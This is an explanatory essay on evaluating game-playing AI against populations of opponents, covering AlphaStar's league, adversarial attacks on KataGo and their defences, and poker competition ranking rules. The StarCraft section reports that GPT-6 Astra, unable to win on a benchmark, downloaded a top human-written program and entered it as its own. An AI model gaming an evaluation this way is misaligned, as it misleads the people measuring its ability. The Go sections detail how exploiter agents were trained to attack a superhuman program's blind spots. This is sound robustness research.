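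Vinyals and colleagues describe their default weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst case instead of the average. In rock-paper-scissors, say the frozen players are rock, paper and scissors, and the learner always throws rock. Against an even mixture it averages 0, as would any other strategy, so it gains nothing by changing. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is 50% against rock, 0% against paper and 100% against scissors. Weighting each opponent by 1 − x, where x is the learner's win rate against it, makes paper the opponent two thirds of the time and rock one third. Always-rock now loses 2/3 per game on average, and switching to either paper or scissors would win 1/3. A learner that throws each option a third of the time has a 50% win rate against every frozen player, so it faces all three equally often and gains nothing by changing.

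A defender of minimax play could fairly say that the league just pursued the usual minimax objective in a game too large to solve. But it did so only partially, because the worst case covered only players already in the league. The exploiters were meant to find the missing players.

The method is still in use. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), for example, uses the x(1 − x) weighting but draws 10% of opponents uniformly at random, so none drops out of training altogether.

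### Where the measures disagree

Vinyals and colleagues tested the design by training versions with parts left out. To save computation, they trained on one map, with Protoss against Protoss, for 10 billion steps. They rated the agents by Elo against a fixed set of test opponents. Their Elo formula uses e where the usual one uses 10, so a 400-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, not 91% as in chess.

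For the make-up of the league, they also reported relative population performance, in which each league fields its best mixture of members:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding exploiters improves both measures, but the gain looks much larger in the population score. By the paper's formula, a lead of 284 Elo points is a 67% chance of winning, a useful but modest gain, while the population score rises tenfold. Part of the reason is that Elo here measures the main agents, while the population score measures the whole league, including its exploiters. A league with more specialists has more agents to choose from even if its main agents are no better. The caption describes the population score as a measure of exploitability,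 but the score depends on the rival league, which the caption doesn't name.

For the choice of opponents, the second measure was an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training:

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

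Plain self-play ranks above PFSP by Elo but below it by lowest win rate. Its Elo is nearly the best of the four designs and 376 points above that of fictitious self-play. Its lowest win rate is clearly the worst, because on average some earlier version beat the current agent more often than not. DeepMind did not have to choose between the two designs because the mixture came top on both measures, though only by 21 Elo points and one percentage point.

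Neither measure is conclusive. A weak agent can do well against its past versions if they were weak too, which probably explains why fictitious self-play had the lowest Elo but a minimum win rate of 69%. The Elo ratings depend on the test opponents, which included 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league. This could favour designs that train against similar exploiters.

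A smaller game has since shown a similar gap between beating other agents and being hard to exploit. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) reports on agents trained on a simplified fighting game in which attacks, blocks and movement counter one another in cycles. One method, EMAgnet, which keeps an agent close to a running average of its earlier selves, beat two versions of a standard learning algorithm head to head. But exploiters trained against frozen copies of the agents scored highest against EMAgnet. PFSP beat all the other methods head to head, yet its exploitability wasn't significantly different from that of the standard algorithm. The researchers tuned the methods only lightly and warn against ranking them on these results.

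They also noticed that all the agents became more reactive as they improved, and less willing to attack an opponent who stood still. That may be sound play by the minimax standard, but a game designer who wants an entertaining computer opponent would still call it a fault.

### What the human games added

Before league training began, each agent learned to imitate people. DeepMind used 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth, then refined the agents on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. With imitation training alone, the agents ranked above 84% of human players on the server where DeepMind later tested them.

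Agents were, in effect, trained to beat the league while still playing somewhat like humans. Training penalized an agent whenever its choices drifted from the imitator's. It also sometimes gave main agents extra reward for following a strategy sampled from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units.

This made an enormous difference to the ratings:

| Use of human games | Elo |
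|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitator's starting point | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for drifting away | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data rated below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitator's rating. When DeepMind also rewarded agents for staying close to human play, the rating rose by another 520 points, more than the exploiters added in the league experiment.

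Vinyals and colleagues explain why an agent that only tries to win gets stuck. For example, an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose games when it first tries aircraft, because using aircraft well takes a long series of correct decisions. Trial and error therefore leads it to give up on aircraft before it learns what they can do. Keeping agents close to human play keeps such strategies in use, both by the main agents and among their opponents.

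The researchers also wanted AlphaStar to play well against the strategies people were likely to use. No human played in the league, but the recorded games were another way of choosing a population of opponents, because they narrowed the search to those strategies.

### The games against people

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking service. Players could opt in to the experiment, but they did not know when they were facing AlphaStar, and AlphaStar had no information about who they were. The service chose the opponents and maps. The final version played 30 games with each race:

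| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

These ratings put AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. But its ratings varied widely between match-ups. The Zerg agent was rated 6,500 against Zerg players and 5,531 against Terran players, although these estimates come from only 6 and 10 games.

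Keeping AlphaStar's identity secret was difficult. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind stopped testing a midway version after 50 games and used several accounts to test the final version.

The secrecy also limits what the result shows. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people played it repeatedly. The 99.8% figure is an average-case result against a large population of players, none of whom could prepare. The Stratego champion who played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks had a much better chance of finding a flaw.

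Critics had raised this problem after an earlier version of AlphaStar won ten exhibition games against two professionals in December 2018. The Escapist pointed out that the professionals never met the same agent twice. They often spotted a weakness during a game but had no second game against that agent in which to exploit it.

Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that the final AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program yet but still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the professionals from the exhibition, said he could still spot weaknesses.

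Comments on a LessWrong forum post, *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, describe a plausible example. A later version of AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four games out of five. In the game it lost, AlphaStar played Terran and kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, even as Serral's late-game units destroyed them. The commenter suspected that the league's Zerg agents had never learned to play the late game, so the Terran agent had never needed to counter it. This is one person's reading of one game, but one would expect training against a limited population to leave gaps like this.

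DeepMind did have evidence that the main agents were growing more robust. As training went on, they performed better against 17 held-out agents that followed strategies the researchers had picked by hand. The main exploiters also became less successful, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a further sign of robustness. That inference is reasonable, but each exploiter trained for at most 4 billion steps before a reset, so exploiters would also have become less successful if the remaining weaknesses took longer to find.

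Researchers with smaller budgets ran into this difficulty. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a project to reproduce league training with less computation, reports that training exploiters for as many steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days between one reset and the next. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, note that exploiters find it harder to discover counter-strategies as training continues. They therefore reward an exploiter during the game for reaching positions that the main agent rates as bad for itself, which gives the exploiter useful feedback long before it wins a game. They found that this sped up training in several games, including the commercial fighting game For Honor. They acknowledge that the extra reward can change which strategy is best for the exploiter, so they don't use it for main agents.

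### Opponent pools since AlphaStar

How broad a pool of opponents needs to be depends on the game. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents by self-play in simulated badminton rallies. For the first 3 million steps, they mostly faced recent versions of themselves. Ding then compared continuing this way with switching to a broader pool, in which 70% of opponents came from the agent's longer history and 10% were simple hand-written players. Across five runs, agents that kept facing recent opponents levelled off at about 3 million steps, while those with the broader pool kept improving until 5 or 6 million.

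Ding suggests that the first group had overfitted to a narrow style. But the ratings came from a fixed pool of saved agents, which probably favours training against a wide range of old versions. The switch also doubled the share of hand-written opponents, so training against old versions may not explain all of the improvement.

Sampling older opponents can also produce a weaker agent. In the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that training against the current agent beat training against saved versions in every comparison, by 1 to 3 percentage points with one learning method and 4 to 6 with another. Agents trained against the current agent even did better against a rule-based player called Smart than agents trained only against Smart. The researchers suspect that Smart kept steering games into the same few situations. Big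 2 usually has four players, so the theory of two-player games doesn't carry over directly, but the result is a reason not to assume that more variety always helps.

A good pool of opponents is also of little use if the scores from it are mostly noise. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite programs for a three-a-side game of capture the flag at sea, and kept the programs that scored best. Their quick test used three games against each opponent. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games per opponent, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The reported p-value of 0.69 implies a sample of about 15 programs, so the true correlation could be much higher. Three games are still clearly too few, because the typical error in a win rate between two evenly matched programs is about 29 percentage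 points after three games, compared with 11 after twenty.

Li and colleagues responded by retesting promising programs over 20 games per opponent, adding each new champion to the pool, and doubling the weight of whichever opponent the champion did worst against. With five equally weighted opponents, the hardest one's share would rise from 20% to 40% and each of the others would fall to 15%. This method is cruder than PFSP but also aims to make the worst match-up matter most.

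They then compared their system, FAMOU, with an existing one called ShinkaEvolve, using the same language model for both:

| System | Win rate against opponents used in training | Win rate against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |

ShinkaEvolve scores higher than FAMOU against familiar opponents but much lower against new ones, so which system looks better depends on the choice of test opponents. Each average comes from three runs, and FAMOU used more computation. Li and colleagues also tried removing their three additions one at a time. Removing the longer tests hurt performance most, even more than removing all three additions together, but they ran each of these variants only once.

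StarCraft still serves as a test, now for programs that language models write. In StarSkirmish, a 2026 benchmark based on the older game StarCraft: Brood War, models try to climb tiers of increasingly strong opponents. Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, unable to get past its rivals, downloaded Stardust, one of the two human-written programs at the top, and entered it in place of its own. The benchmark's creator restored Astra's code, and according to Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026), it was beating top-tier programs within hours. The borrowed program would have been effective against every program ranked below Stardust, but a copy can only break even on average against Stardust itself.

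## Go: a superhuman program beaten by a player that amateurs beat

AlphaStar faced exploiters throughout its training, but KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing itself. In 2022, when KataGo was already far better than any human, researchers trained an exploiter against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that this exploiter, which the paper calls an adversary, beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though it loses to beginners.

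### How the adversary learned to win

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19×19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search that tries out continuations before each move. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that beyond about 128 visits it is superhuman.

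The researchers froze KataGo and trained a much smaller network to beat it. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. Because the adversary first played at random and would have lost every game to the full program, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it improved, they moved on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

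A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points under the computer rules in force. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

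### Who beats whom

The new adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that an amateur can stop such attacks virtually every time by capturing the small group inside before losing the ring.

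One of Wang's co-authors, a novice at Go, beat both adversaries, winning against the ring-capturing one by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Stronger evidence comes from KGS, an online Go server where the team let the public play this adversary for a month. Over more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, because it predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the adversaries transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo.

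Against KataGo without the passing patch, the same adversary did this well, using 600 visits of its own:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, which found a winning move with 500,000 visits in eight of ten positions where it had gone wrong with 1,600. But Wang and colleagues also tested it with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five. Even ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

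A person can also learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and an expert player, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS at the time, without computer help. Pelrine also beat that program after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, when each played with 100,000 visits.

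The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people who don't know the trick, and even a novice beats the adversary. Nobody designed this cycle as an example, whereas the enormous theoretical cycles in Go come from signalling strategies designed for that purpose. The researchers estimated KataGo's strength by chaining together Elo differences between programs, which assumes that results at high levels are transitive, and the cycle undermines that assumption. Their conclusion that KataGo is superhuman is still safe, because the chain starts from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and KataGo's margin over people is large.

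Wang and colleagues present the cycle as a problem for the idea that Go becomes more transitive as players improve. Nash clustering illustrates the problem. If the only players are KataGo, a professional, the novice and the adversary, and every result is certain, the equilibrium gives KataGo, the professional and the adversary a third of the weight each. These three form the top cluster, and the novice is alone in the second. The adversary loses to the novice and is in the top cluster only because it beats KataGo. A defender of the spinning-top hypothesis could reply that KataGo is stronger than people but still far from the best possible play, and that seems right.

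This weakness would barely lower KataGo's average win rate across opponents. If it played 100 opponents equally often, beating 99 professionals every time and always losing to one adversary, it would still win 99% of its games.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first attack, then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

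| Defended program | Its visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

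The adversary that won 91% of its games used a new attack. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing. The attack behind the 56% result against the later network used another ring of stones, larger and more oblong than the original.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. Each defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Given enough search, the defenders learned to beat the attackers they had trained against and earlier ones. The final defender still lost 42% of its games against the final attacker at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which started from a version of the original that had not yet discovered rings, developed its own ring attack and won 81% of its games at 512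 visits.

This defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended KataGo network from which training had started won 66% of its games against the final defender, with 4,096 visits each. The final defender beats the original adversary, which beats the undefended network, which beats the final defender, so the three form another cycle. Which of the two KataGo networks is better depends on whether the opponent is a normal program or the original adversary.

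The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from neighbouring points, so it might misjudge a ring that stretches over a large area, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reaches the level of top humans with 32,768 visits; it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games without further training, and a retrained version won 78%. The 467% in the table is a little misleading because it includes the compute used to train the original adversary. The retraining alone took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer.

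### Is self-play the cause?

Players have used ring attacks against several strong Go programs, so the cause is probably something these programs share. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. In self-play, a program faces only an opponent with its own strength and habits, so training gives it little incentive to explore, and it may settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings.

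They reach this conclusion by elimination, without training a comparable program against a more varied population, and they allow that the fault may lie with deep learning more generally. David Wu, who created KataGo, puts more weight on missing examples. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that the network relies on rules of thumb about which groups are safe. These rules work for ordinary groups but fail for rings, which rarely occur in training. Adding examples by hand corrects most cases, but rings vary in size and combine with other fights in too many ways to cover them all.

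The two explanations overlap, because self-play determines which positions the network sees. A 2025 experiment designed for another purpose helps to separate them. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. Using 24 of the adversary's recorded games, they report an "attack probability" of 70% for an ordinary convolutional network and 24% for one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. A network can evidently have this weakness without having played itself. Human games presumably contain few rings as well, so the result fits Wu's explanation better than one based on self-play alone.

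The drop from 70% to 24% suggests that network design matters more than the pure transformer's failure implied. But these were known attacks, and all of Tseng's defences did well against the original adversary. The nine rounds of training are also evidence that adding opponents isn't enough if they are too alike. Every attacker in that series used some form of ring, and small changes in its shape fooled the defender again.

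### Why exploitability can't rank these programs

The minimax approach to cycles was to judge an agent by its exploitability, which works in principle for Go. Go is simpler than rock-paper-scissors in one way, because a perfect player does not need to randomise. Nothing is hidden or left to chance, the rules prevent endless repetition, and White received 6.5 points for moving second in these matches, so the half point rules out a draw. One colour can therefore force a win with a fixed strategy.

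The trouble starts with imperfect players, as a much smaller game shows. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can force a win by always leaving a multiple of three. Suppose Ann plays this way, except that she takes two from a pile of four. Bob takes two whenever he can. Moving first against an opponent who chooses at random, Ann wins 75% of the time and Bob wins 25%.

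Both have exploitability 1, the maximum. An opponent who knows Ann's habit takes two counters from the six she leaves, leaves her the pile of four, and wins every time. When Ann moves second, a perfect opponent wins anyway. In any game without chance, hidden information or draws, a player who never randomises has an exploitability of either 0 or 1.

Randomising can produce intermediate values. If Ann made her mistake only one time in ten, her exploitability would be 0.1. KataGo's search is also partly random, so its exploitability may be slightly below 1. But a game of Go lasts hundreds of moves and gives many chances for mistakes, so the values for all existing programs are probably close to 1, and nobody can compute them.

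An adversary's results give a lower bound on a program's exploitability. If the two sides take each colour equally often, an adversary that wins a share w of its games averages 2w − 1 per game, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.95 with 4,096 visits and 0.44 with ten million. The 56% result against the May 2024 network gives a bound of only 0.12. The 42% result gives −0.16, which adds no information because a copy of the defended program would average 0 against it. That result is alarming only because the adversary took so much less compute to train and plays a strategy that Tseng and colleagues call weak and degenerate.

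### Ranking programs by the cost of beating them

Timbers and colleagues had suggested measuring how much training an exploiter needs. Tseng and colleagues formalize this as training-compute robustness. For a program π and a number p, it is the least computation needed to train an adversary that uses no more computation per move than π and beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games. When p is one half, the robustness can't exceed the computation used to train π, since a second copy of π would win half the time. If the attacker can copy π's network, the robustness is zero.

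Unlike exploitability, this measure could distinguish Ann from Bob in a game large enough for her mistake to be hard to find. In practice, researchers can only put an upper bound on it. A successful attack shows that beating the program takes no more than a certain amount of effort, but a failed attack may just mean that the attacker was weak.

During the nine rounds, the attackers trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth defenders did badly, so those defenders looked unusually robust. The final attacker later beat all three, even when the defenders searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training, and that the three defenders were no more robust than the last one.

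The results also depend on the search budget. The adversary that won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, a third adversary went from 91.5% to 5% over the same range. It passes for its first few moves, and changing one of KataGo's default settings defeats it. But the final attacker from the nine rounds, which took more computation to train than either of these, won 59% at 4,096 visits. Someone who had only the other two adversaries would have concluded that 4,096 visits made the program fairly safe.

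Tseng and colleagues therefore add a separate measure, inference-compute robustness, which is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. They also define human robustness, which a program lacks if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, would reliably avoid its losing mistakes. None of the defended programs has it. Human robustness is perhaps the most natural of the three measures, but the standard depends on whether the person is a novice, a professional or a world champion.

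All three definitions require choosing which opponents or attack methods to consider, since nobody can try them all. In Go, the minimax standard still identifies a perfect player without reference to any population of opponents, but the practical substitutes for ranking imperfect players depend on one.

### A defect in the player or in the objective?

A simpler reading is that KataGo has a bug and the objective is fine. The rules of Go determine whether a move turns a won game into a lost one, regardless of the opponent, and KataGo makes such moves when it fails to protect its ring. A perfect player would not have this weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, each throw loses to another however well anybody plays. Tseng and colleagues lean towards this reading when they call Go a favourable case for robustness because a zero-sum game has no fundamental conflict between ordinary strength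 and resistance to attack.

This is correct about what counts as a mistake, but it gives less guidance about which mistakes to fix first, and a trainer with limited resources has to decide. KataGo's developers devoted well under 1% of self-play games to rings because they wanted to preserve its normal strength. Tseng and colleagues devoted 18% to games against the latest attacker and knowingly accepted some loss of strength. Neither figure follows from the rules of Go. Both programs remained beatable, so the minimax standard doesn't show which is better unless someone can measure small differences in exploitability.

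More computation may ease the conflict. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also suggest PSRO and the methods behind a strong Stratego program, which might discover such attacks during training.

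### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's training has continued, and Wu says in the Go Magic interview that it now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, and expects that KataGo will continue to evaluate some rings incorrectly if they are large enough and in the right surroundings.

In October 2025 the developers added an optional memory for blind spots. If a user steps through a variation until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the program can use that move in its analysis when the user steps back. This helps someone studying a game, but it wouldn't help KataGo avoid a trap it had never encountered. KataGo's May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announce experimental support for training transformers. The first official transformer networks followed that summer,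 and AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's games, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

Neither the notes nor AI Sensei reports a test against a newly trained adversary. The stronger play is encouraging, but KataGo was already superhuman when the first adversary beat it, and Tseng's own transformer lost to a ring attack. Ju and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect networks that combine both designs to do better.

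KataGo's *Extra Networks* page also describes networks that volunteers have tuned for different aims. One, posted in April 2025, is probably as strong as the official networks in normal games or slightly stronger, but its blind spots may be less well corrected. Another, from September 2025, seems to have been tuned to beat superhuman opponents. According to the page, it may be fragile in unfamiliar situations and play poor moves when it is behind, so people reviewing their own games may be better off with a different network.

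## Poker: two rules for naming the winner

In Go, winning by half a point is as good as winning by fifty, but in poker the size of a win matters because the winner keeps the chips. AAAI, the research association that hosted the Annual Computer Poker Competition, listed "the desire to maximize utility instead of simply winning" among the features that set poker apart. Winning more at poker means winning more chips, but the rules don't settle which opponents' chips should count.

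Research groups and hobbyists entered programs in this competition from 2006 onward. The main game was two-player Texas hold'em, in which each player gets two private cards and bets over four rounds as five shared cards appear. Bet sizes are fixed in the limit version, while in no-limit a player can bet any number of chips.

The organisers came to use two rules for naming a winner. *Baby Tartanian8* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) describes both. Total bankroll ranks programs by their winnings against all opponents. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the program with the lowest winnings and recalculates the totals among those left, until one remains. Each removal changes the evaluation population, and only the strongest programs are left when the runoff decides the top places.

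### The same matches in opposite orders

The 2008 no-limit event shows the effect most clearly, because both orders come from the same programs and the same hands. *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) gives the results in small bets per hand, after 100,000 hands for each pair:

| | Tartanian2 | BluffBot | Hyperborean | Ballarat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | – | −0.611 | −0.625 | 5.371 | 1.378 |
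| BluffBot | 0.611 | – | −0.109 | 2.566 | 1.023 |
| Hyperborean | 0.625 | 0.109 | – | 2.130 | 0.954 |
| Ballarat | −5.371 | −2.566 | −2.130 | – | −3.355 |

By total bankroll, the order is Tartanian2, BluffBot, Hyperborean, Ballarat. The runoff eliminates Ballarat first. The averages among the remaining three are 0.367 for Hyperborean, 0.251 for BluffBot and −0.618 for Tartanian2, so Tartanian2 is eliminated next, and Hyperborean beats BluffBot in the final pairing. The runoff thus reverses the order of the top three. Tartanian2 lost to both Hyperborean and BluffBot, and led on bankroll only because it won more than twice as much from Ballarat as either of them did.

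This table has no cycle. Hyperborean beat everyone, BluffBot beat Tartanian2 and Ballarat, and Tartanian2 beat Ballarat. So two reasonable rules can disagree completely even when each player beats everyone ranked below it, as long as the margins of victory don't follow that order.

The limit event that year was similar. GS4-Beta came first by bankroll despite losing to four of its eight opponents, while a version of Hyperborean that beat all eight of its opponents came third. Without the two weakest programs, GS4-Beta would have finished fifth.

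The first competition, in 2006, contained a cycle. Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 0.53 small bets per hand, Monash beat Teddy by 1.17, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 0.19. The smallest of these margins is more than six times its standard deviation, so the cycle is very unlikely to be due to luck. Hyperborean beat all three. Without it, Monash would have won by bankroll and BluffBot by runoff. With Hyperborean in the field, both rules give the same order, because it won enough more from Monash than from BluffBot to put BluffBot ahead on bankroll.

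### What the runoff rewards

A program that beats every rival head to head always wins a runoff. Every chip one program wins is lost by another, so the remaining programs' averages add up to zero and the lowest can't be positive. The unbeaten program's average is positive at every stage, so it is never the lowest and never goes out. An exact equilibrium program never loses on average, so it could go out only in a tie. Minimax play should therefore do best under the runoff rule and struggle under total bankroll.

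The two rules produced different winners in the 2012 no-limit event. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, by a member of the University of Alberta team behind Hyperborean, reports that Hyperborean did not lose a single match. Hyperborean won the runoff but came second by bankroll to Little.Rock, which had taken a lot of chips from some of the weaker entries.

In the 2010 limit event, PULPO won by bankroll and Rockhopper won the runoff, and neither made the top three in the other division. The results published by the Computer Poker Research Group (2010), the Alberta team, also list separate entries, Hyperborean-TBR (total bankroll) and Hyperborean-IRO (instant runoff). A team that builds one program for each rule evidently thinks the rules require different players. These separate entries also mean that the two divisions had partly different fields, so the contrast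 between PULPO and Rockhopper is weaker evidence than the 2008 table.

Waugh (2017), in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, gives the results for 13 entries in milliblinds per hand, or thousandths of the larger forced bet. A program's runoff score is its average against only the programs that finished above it. Six of the 13:

| Program | Bankroll score | Bankroll place | Runoff score | Runoff place |
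|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermission | 330 ± 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PokerBot5 | 327 ± 11 | 2 | −209 ± 11 | 5 |
| Feste | 305 ± 11 | 3 | −35 ± 9 | 2 |
| HITCZ | 246 ± 13 | 4 | −68 ± 9 | 3 |
| RobotShark | 245 ± 12 | 5 | −48 ± 9 | 4 |
| Slumbot | 34 ± 13 | 7 | −107 ± 13 | 6 |

RobotShark's name has a different suffix in each list, so it was probably two programs. PokerBot5, which has the same name in both, nearly tied with Intermission on bankroll, and Waugh gives just over 65% confidence in their order. But PokerBot5 lost an average of 209 milliblinds per hand to the four programs that finished above it in the runoff, far more than the margin of error. It must have won nearly 600 per hand from the other eight to make up for those losses.

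PokerBot5 finished as high as fifth only because it beat Slumbot. When six programs remained, Slumbot had the lowest average, −107 milliblinds per hand, and was eliminated. PokerBot5 averaged −209 against the other four, so it must have beaten Slumbot by about 300 or more to stay above −107. It was eliminated next.

The two rules can seem to disagree because the matches were flawed. Brown and Sandholm's program, Baby Tartanian8, won the 2016 no-limit event by bankroll, but the organisers first announced that it had come third in the runoff. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, explains that the extra matches meant to separate the top four had all used the same sequence of cards. After new matches, Baby Tartanian8 had won the runoff too. Small differences between poker players also take many hands to establish. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, estimate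 that a limit player who is better by 0.01 small bets per hand needs more than a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead.

### Exact exploitability in limit hold'em

If the runoff favours minimax play, the least exploitable programs should do best in it. For years nobody could check this, because two-player limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 game states, and visiting each once would take ten years at three billion states per second.

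Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced the work to 76 days of processor time, or about a day on 72 processors. Their method walks through the public part of the game, meaning the bets and the shared cards, and handles all the private hands a player might hold at each point together. It also treats hands that differ only in their suits as the same wherever the suits don't matter. The answer is still exact. With the developers' help, they measured seven programs from the 2010 competition, in milliblinds per hand:

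| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper | Best known placing in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean-IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 | 3rd in runoff |
| Hyperborean-TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 | 2nd by bankroll |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 | 2nd in runoff |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – | 1st in runoff |
| GS6-IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 | – |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 | 1st by bankroll |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 | – |

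For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750, the average of the two forced bets. Professionals think a strong player should win at least 50.

Among the top three programs in the runoff, the most exploitable finished first and the least exploitable finished third. The margins between them were tiny, though, and the rest of the table fits the minimax standard better. Apart from PULPO, the programs less exploitable than Rockhopper lost to it by a few milliblinds at most, and the more exploitable ones lost much more. Low exploitability seems to have been a decent guide to which programs would be competitive, but not to which would win.

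Exploitability measures only the most a program can lose. Rockhopper won 3 milliblinds per hand from Hyperborean-IRO, which could have lost as many as 135. Johanson and colleagues doubt that any opponent could win the full amount without knowing the program's whole strategy in advance.

PULPO was designed to be more exploitable than the other programs, which tried to approximate an equilibrium. It never randomised, and this made it better at beating weak opponents. It lost only 9 per hand to Rockhopper, a strong program, so the extra exploitability did it little harm even there.

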